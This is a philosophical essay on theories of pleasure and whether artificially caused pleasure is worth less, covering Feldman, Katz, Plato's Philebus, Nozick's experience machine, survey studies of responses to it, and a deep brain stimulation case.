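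If attraction instead always comes with a feeling, Twin Bob is impossible, because his different attitudes would make his day feel different. But the best-known argument for attitudinal theories is that pleasures have no feeling in common. Derek Parfit compared the pleasure of drinking when very thirsty with the pleasures of music, solving a hard problem, a tragedy, and knowing that one's child is happy. If all of these involve a feeling of attraction, they do share a feeling, and the argument counts as much against the attitudinal theory as against its rival.

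An attitudinal theorist could say that attraction sometimes feels like enthusiasm and sometimes like yearning. But a felt-quality theorist could likewise say that pleasure sometimes feels like satisfaction and sometimes like excitement. Pallies and Dietz consider a compromise, on which a feeling of attraction is sufficient but not necessary for pleasure. They imagine Cara, who has a splendid day at an amusement park without that feeling. On this view, her twin could have a day that feels identical but is miserable, so the compromise doesn't solve the problem.

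Pallies and Dietz claim to have shown that "the attitude theory" is two theories with different drawbacks, not to have refuted attitudinal theories. An optimizer would act very differently depending on which of the two it followed.

| What the machine produces | Felt-quality theory | Attitudinal theory, attitude need not be felt | Attitudinal theory, attitude always felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete feel of an enjoyable day, without the attitude | Pleasure | No pleasure | Impossible |
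| The attitude, during a wretched day that feels the same as before | No pleasure | Pleasure | Impossible |
| The feel and the attitude together | Pleasure | Pleasure | Pleasure |

The middle row is a good reason not to base a machine on the version where the attitude can go unfelt. If the attitude is always felt, the machine can't produce it without changing how the person's day feels, so in practice it would aim at much the same thing as a machine based on a felt-quality theory.

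### Waking up cheerful

Any theory on which pleasure needs an object has to account for good moods. Someone may wake up cheerful without being cheerful about anything. Sleep or sunshine may cause a good mood without being what the mood is about. Katz thinks Feldman's theory doesn't fit such moods, or the pleasure of a nap or a daydream.

Feldman could answer that a cheerful person is pleased about things in general, but this seems strained, since the person may have no view about things in general. Someone who extended Heathwood's theory to moods could say that the person wants the sensations that come with the mood, such as a feeling of lightness. That works when the person notices those sensations, but cheerful people are often busy with something else. Whether anyone can want a sensation they aren't attending to is part of the dispute over unnoticed pleasures.

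Katz also describes a medieval example, discussed by John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, in which the attitude seems to be present without the pleasure. A depressed scholar understands something he has learned and embraces it as good, but it gives him no pleasure. Feldman could reply that valuing something is not the same as being pleased about it, so the scholar lacks the relevant attitude. But Katz points out that depression dampens pleasure generally and that drugs can restore it, whereas no drug restores all of a person's beliefs and nothing else. This suggests that pleasure is tied more closely to particular brain systems than an attitude like belief is.

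He suggests that pleasure may be a welcoming stance towards experience. It can attach to a particular thing, such as a swim or a piece of news, but can also exist without any object. Fried's patient would then be an extreme case of something ordinary. The current put her in a welcoming state, which attached to the surgeons because they were there.

If Katz is right about good moods, a pleasure can lack an object without anything having gone wrong. Amusement, pride, gratitude and relief are different because they have formal objects. Someone who is amused at nothing is missing something that a merely cheerful person isn't. An optimizer that used a drug to make people cheerful would give them a pleasure that never needed an object, although the drug would replace the sleep or sunshine that usually causes it. If the drug made them proud instead, their pride would have no object or would attach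 to whatever they happened to be looking at.

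## Is a pleasure worth less when its cause is artificial?

Two people could agree that Fried's patient was truly amused while the current was on, and about which state of her brain the amusement was, but still disagree about whether it was worth as much to her as amusement at a good joke. The same kind of question arises when a father keeps his daughter's first drawing and would probably refuse to swap it for a perfect copy on identical paper. Chemists couldn't settle whether he is being sentimental or would really lose something by examining both sheets, because nobody disputes what the sheets are made of.

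Hedonists about well-being think a pleasure is worth no less when its cause is artificial. They hold that a life is good or bad for the person living it only because of its pleasures and pains. On this view, two pleasures that feel the same and last equally long are worth the same, whatever produced them.

Critics of hedonism are usually more troubled by pleasures that rest on a falsehood, or that aren't a response to anything, than by pleasures with artificial causes. They rarely object to artificial causes as such. Hardly anyone, for example, thinks less of a dinner party because wine added to the pleasure.

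### Plato's false pleasures

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates claims that pleasures can be false, just as beliefs can. A man who expects to come into a lot of gold may picture himself enjoying it, and the picture pleases him now. If the gold never comes, Socrates thinks both the expectation and the pleasure are false. Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, replies that only the belief is false. Socrates accepts that the man really is pleased, just as someone with a false belief really does believe something, but he thinks the pleasure misrepresents the world.

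This complaint applies to the parent who is proud of a daughter whose ship has been destroyed, but not to a patient with a warm glow that isn't about anything, because such a glow has no content that could be false.

Another of Socrates' arguments does apply to her. He asks Protarchus whether he would choose a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or true belief. Protarchus at first says that he would need nothing else, but he has no answer when Socrates points out that he could not know he was enjoying himself, remember past enjoyment or look forward to more, and would be living the life of a mollusc. Bostrom's copied minds, which replay one recorded minute of ecstasy for ever, live much like the mollusc. A hedonist can reply that the life seems poor to Protarchus because he is imagining it from outside, where there is nothing interesting to see.

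### Nozick's tank

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside for their sake. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

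Nozick suggests that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. And the tank confines them to a world made by other people. He then imagines machines that would supply what is missing. One turns you into the sort of person you want to be, and another produces any result in the world that you would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because they live people's lives for them.

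In 1989 Nozick returned to the experience machine and came closer to the idea of a proper object. He argues that we want our emotions, or at least some important ones, to be based on facts and "to be fitting". He asks whether we would wish our children a life whose satisfactions all depended on deception, with critics who only pretended to admire their work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. He adds that we want contact with reality because it matters, and that it would matter even if we didn't want it.

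A careful statement of the argument has several steps. The first three come from Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, and the fourth from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*:

1. As far as anyone can tell from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, most reasonable people prefer reality.
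3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. Something other than pleasure is therefore good for people, and hedonism is false.

The third and fourth steps don't follow with certainty from the steps before them. Most people value wealth, for example, but it would be odd to conclude that anyone who doesn't is mistaken. Hedonists can therefore look for a better explanation of the refusals.

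Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that pleasure in the tank is worth less than other pleasure. Nozick says the machine might give pleasures that are "quite acceptable in limited doses". He objects that a whole life in the tank would lack other goods. On this view, an artificial pleasure that doesn't replace any of those goods keeps its full value.

### Discounting pleasures for falsehood

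The attitudinal theorist Fred Feldman has described a truth-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure is itself worth more when what the person is pleased about is true. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gives this as an example of a hedonism that counts more than how life feels from the inside.

The table below applies the idea with invented figures. Pleasure in something true counts in full, and pleasure in something false counts for a fifth.

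| Life | Pleasure in true things | Pleasure in false things | Total pleasure | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life with a few illusions | 60 | 10 | 70 | 60 + 2 = 62 |
| The machine, with pleasure only in imagined achievements | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| The machine, with half the pleasure in sensations | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 + 20 = 120 |
| An implant that produces a warm glow | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

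The simple hedonist prefers either version of the machine to the ordinary life. With the discount, a machine that supplied only imagined achievements would have to produce more than 310 units of pleasure to be the better choice.

People who dislike artificial pleasure will like the last two rows less. Feldman analyses sensory pleasure as being pleased that one is having a certain sensation. A person in the tank who imagines swimming in the sea is wrong about the sea but right that she is having those sensations, so her pleasure in them counts in full. The implant patient's pleasure meets this standard even more clearly, because she is pleased to be feeling a glow and really is feeling it. An optimizer that used this theory would stop producing pleasure in imaginary novels and produce glows instead.

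Feldman also describes adjusting a pleasure's value for whether its object deserves to have pleasure taken in it. A critic of the implant could say that a glow deserves very little. But someone then has to decide how much each sensation deserves, and that decision settles the question about the implant before anyone calculates the pleasure's value.

### Other reasons to refuse the machine

Hedonists can point out that a pleasure based on a false belief is no less pleasant while it lasts. Hobbes enjoyed believing that he had squared the circle, and his mistake didn't lessen the enjoyment. When we pity a deceived person, we may be imagining the moment when they find out, which never comes in Nozick's example. This reply is strong against the claim that such pleasures feel hollow, but Nozick claims instead that something can be bad for people even if they never feel it. Hedonists who reply this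 way assume that this is impossible.

People also find it hard to accept the terms of the thought experiment. In Weijers's test of Nozick's original question, about a third of those who refused the machine showed imaginative resistance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For instance, some worried that the machine would break down, and others said they had responsibilities to other people, although the scenario rules this out. Philosophers are no better at accepting the terms. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found such failures in 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did, and concludes that philosophers can't claim to be immune to the biases of untrained people.

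Another reply is that people may refuse to enter the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The same bias can lead them to keep an old car or vote for whoever is already in office.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein goes further, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even a desire for reality over pleasure grew out of a search for pleasure. Neuroscience counts against this, because "wanting" can change without a matching change in "liking". Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no stronger "liking" reactions when they get it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, still enjoy chocolate milk.

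The same findings refute the claim that people are moved only by pleasure, but they leave open whether anything else is good for people. Some opponents of hedonism nevertheless use them to argue that nobody should build a machine that only maximizes pleasure, since people evidently want other things too. An addict may desperately want a dose that he won't enjoy, but his craving doesn't show that the dose has some value other than pleasure. These critics therefore have to show that the desire for a true friend or a real achievement is better evidence of value than the craving is. That seems plausible, because most people still endorse those desires when they reflect on them, but the dopamine findings aren't evidence for it.

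### Surveys about the machine

If status quo bias explains the refusals, people should be more willing to choose the machine when they imagine they are already in it. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 study of undergraduates, which The Chronicle of Higher Education described at the time. The students imagined a stranger telling them that their whole life so far had been a computer program and asking whether they wanted to unplug. Some learned nothing about their real life, some learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and some learned that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

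Weijers objected that De Brigard had only reversed the bias, since the machine was now the familiar option. He asked students about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and won't remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring any effect on his family and society.

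Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a similar story, except that Boris would be equally happy either way.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with an "experience pill", which gives people the pleasure but leaves their view of the world intact. Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high with no imaginary world, and to say whether this would be a good future that we should want to bring about.

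| Study | Situation | Share choosing the machine or pill, or approving |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, about 80 students | Boris, much happier in the machine | 54.5% |
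| Rowland, 81 people online | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |
| Inglis | Everyone on a pure pleasure machine | 5.3% |

The rise from 16% to around half suggests that familiarity matters, but it doesn't measure how much. The two figures come from different students on different continents, and De Brigard's groups were small. Only 24 people answered the prison version, and three of them chose reality. If the Monaco group was about the same size, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%.

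People may also want to stay in the machine out of attachment. In De Brigard's scenario, someone who unplugs loses everyone they have ever known. Basil Smith raised this problem in 2011, and Weijers reports that Smith's own experiments suggest attachment may significantly exaggerate the apparent bias. A mother who won't leave her simulated children isn't obviously irrational. She may care about her children and not merely about the feeling of having them, which is the same concern that makes other people reject the machine.

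Rowland argues that the results for Boris are compatible with valuing reality. A person may think reality is good in itself but that a great deal of extra pleasure outweighs it. This would also explain why so many more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. When Rowland made Boris's happiness equal in both lives, 73 of the 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

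This result isn't decisive, because people in Rowland's study could choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Even someone 99% sure that only pleasure matters would have a reason to choose the real life, in case reality adds something. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. He replies that people had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, so it's unlikely that many were convinced hedonists choosing at random. But the result doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality, which was the point of Nozick's original question.

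The pill resembles an implant more than the tank does. Someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and has real friends. She loses only the match between her feelings and her situation, and about half the participants would accept this. They may have accepted it because pills are more familiar than tanks, so the result doesn't prove that people care less about having feelings that fit their situation than about having true beliefs. But it is evidence against reading refusals of Nozick's machine as a rejection of all artificial pleasure.

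Inglis's 5.3% seems to support the opposite view, since that machine also provides pleasure about nothing. But the question concerned the future of the whole world, which invites a moral judgement, and in that future nobody does anything else. A person on the pill can still cook, argue and bring up a child. People may object to universal bliss mostly because of what it would replace.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains the refusals to enter Nozick's tank by status quo bias, and adds aversion to risk. He discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. But real people control the other characters in Second Life, so someone who falls in love there has a real person to love, which the tank doesn't offer.

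### A patient who asked for a higher voltage

Doctors have already had to answer a question like the one about the pill. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins describe a 33-year-old man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. While adjusting the device, his doctor tried a range of voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety at each. At the higher settings he felt extremely happy, and at the highest he found it too much. They agreed on a moderate setting. The next day he said he felt fine but asked the doctor to turn the voltage up a little so that he could be happier in the coming weeks, and the doctor refused.

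Someone who thinks the doctor was right might have any of three complaints about the happier setting.

One reason to think so is that the extra happiness would not be about anything. This reason is weak here because the man was asking for a better mood, and moods may not need to be about anything. We don't tell naturally cheerful patients to be less cheerful until something good happens.

Another objection is that he couldn't properly consent. He clearly asked for the change, but the accumbens is heavily involved in "wanting", so the device may have helped produce the request. B-19, who pressed his button thousands of times, also wanted more. The doctor could test this by asking the man for his reasons on several days, at the moderate setting, and checking whether they stayed the same.

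The remaining objection is that more stimulation would damage the rest of his life. Strong stimulation near this site can make people reckless, sleepless or overconfident, and someone who feels wonderful all the time may not notice that his marriage is failing. Doctors can check for these effects, and if they don't appear, the objection no longer applies.

A doctor with no view about the value of artificial happiness could also refuse, because his job is to treat illness and the patient was no longer asking him to.

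The same complaints apply unevenly to other cases.

| Case | Is a proper object missing? | Is consent missing? | Does it harm the rest of the person's life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's machine puts electrodes in everyone's brain | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| The woman in 1986 who stimulated herself all day | Yes | Unclear, since she may have been unable to stop | Yes |
| The man who asked for a higher voltage | Perhaps, but a mood may not need one | Probably not | Possibly |
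| Someone chooses Nozick's machine for life | Yes, most of the beliefs are false | No | The machine replaces it |
| Nobody tells the parent that the ship was destroyed | Yes, the daughter is dead | Yes | It prevents the parent from mourning |

None of these cases isolates the effect of the missing object. To do that, we can imagine a woman who takes a harmless pill on a free evening, feels delighted for an hour while looking at a wall, and goes to work as usual the next day. Some people would still say that her hour was worth less than an hour of delight with friends. That may be true, since time with friends can have value beyond the delight. It is much harder to say that her delight was worth less than the same delight caused by sunshine. Much of the horror of the electrode cases seems to come from the lack of consent and the ruined lives, which are good reasons to condemn them but not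 to discount the pleasure.

### Does it matter if pleasure is a brain state?

If pleasure is a brain state, an implant that produces that state produces the same thing as a joke. To conclude that the two pleasures are worth the same, we must also assume that a pleasure's value depends on the state alone and not on how the state is connected to anything else. But a father values his child's drawing more than a physically identical copy because of who made it.

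Katz offers some support for thinking that the state itself matters. He is a realist about hedonic value, meaning he thinks pleasure is good and suffering is bad, whatever anyone wants. He considers someone so depressed that they have lost every desire that treatment would serve. If reasons came only from desires, this person would have no reason to accept a treatment that would work, which Katz finds hard to believe. He thinks the reason comes from how much better the person would feel. On this view, an implant that relieved the depression would give even this patient something good.

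In reply to sceptics who trace our belief that pleasure is good to evolution, Katz argues that pleasure plausibly tracks something real, an animal's physical condition. Young mammals show how they feel, and their parents respond with food, warmth and comfort. On this account, our sense that pleasure is good may be a kind of perception. The argument fits the implant poorly, because an implant makes a person feel well without improving their physical condition. This breaks the connection that is supposed to make the feeling trustworthy. Katz can reply that pleasure is good because of how it feels, and that its link with health only explains how we came to notice this.

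He argues that hedonic value gives an objective basis to part of ethics, and that neuroscience will help decide whether this is right. He doesn't claim that pleasure is the only good, so a person could accept his whole argument and still think the proud parent has a reason to want the truth about the ship.

Some hedonists try to rule out that further reason by appealing to how we know about pleasure. They say we are directly acquainted with our own experiences, so anyone who attends to a pleasure can see that it is good, just as they can see how bright a yellow looks. On this view, nobody has that kind of access to the value of truth or friendship, so pleasure is the only thing whose value we can be sure of.

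This argument relies on two meanings of "good". I can tell that a hot bath feels good by attending to it, but the hedonist needs the claim that there is reason to promote the feeling. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can enjoy the same bath just as much, without missing anything about the experience, and still deny that anyone has a reason to run baths. If the hedonist replies that we also have a special insight into the reason, defenders of truth and friendship can claim a special insight of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly cautions that although pleasure "presents as good", and experiencing it may help people form the idea of goodness, this doesn't give them justified confidence about what pleasure is or whether it is good.

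In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that our idea of goodness comes from the way pleasure feels, so that calling something good means, at bottom, that it has that feeling. If she is right, we are directly acquainted with goodness, and the implant's pleasure is as good as any other that feels the same. But her argument depends entirely on this definition, which we can't confirm by attending to how a hot bath feels. The definition also implies that the father who thinks he would lose something good by accepting the copy, even if he never found out, is contradicting himself. Yet even people who think he is wrong seem to understand what he means.
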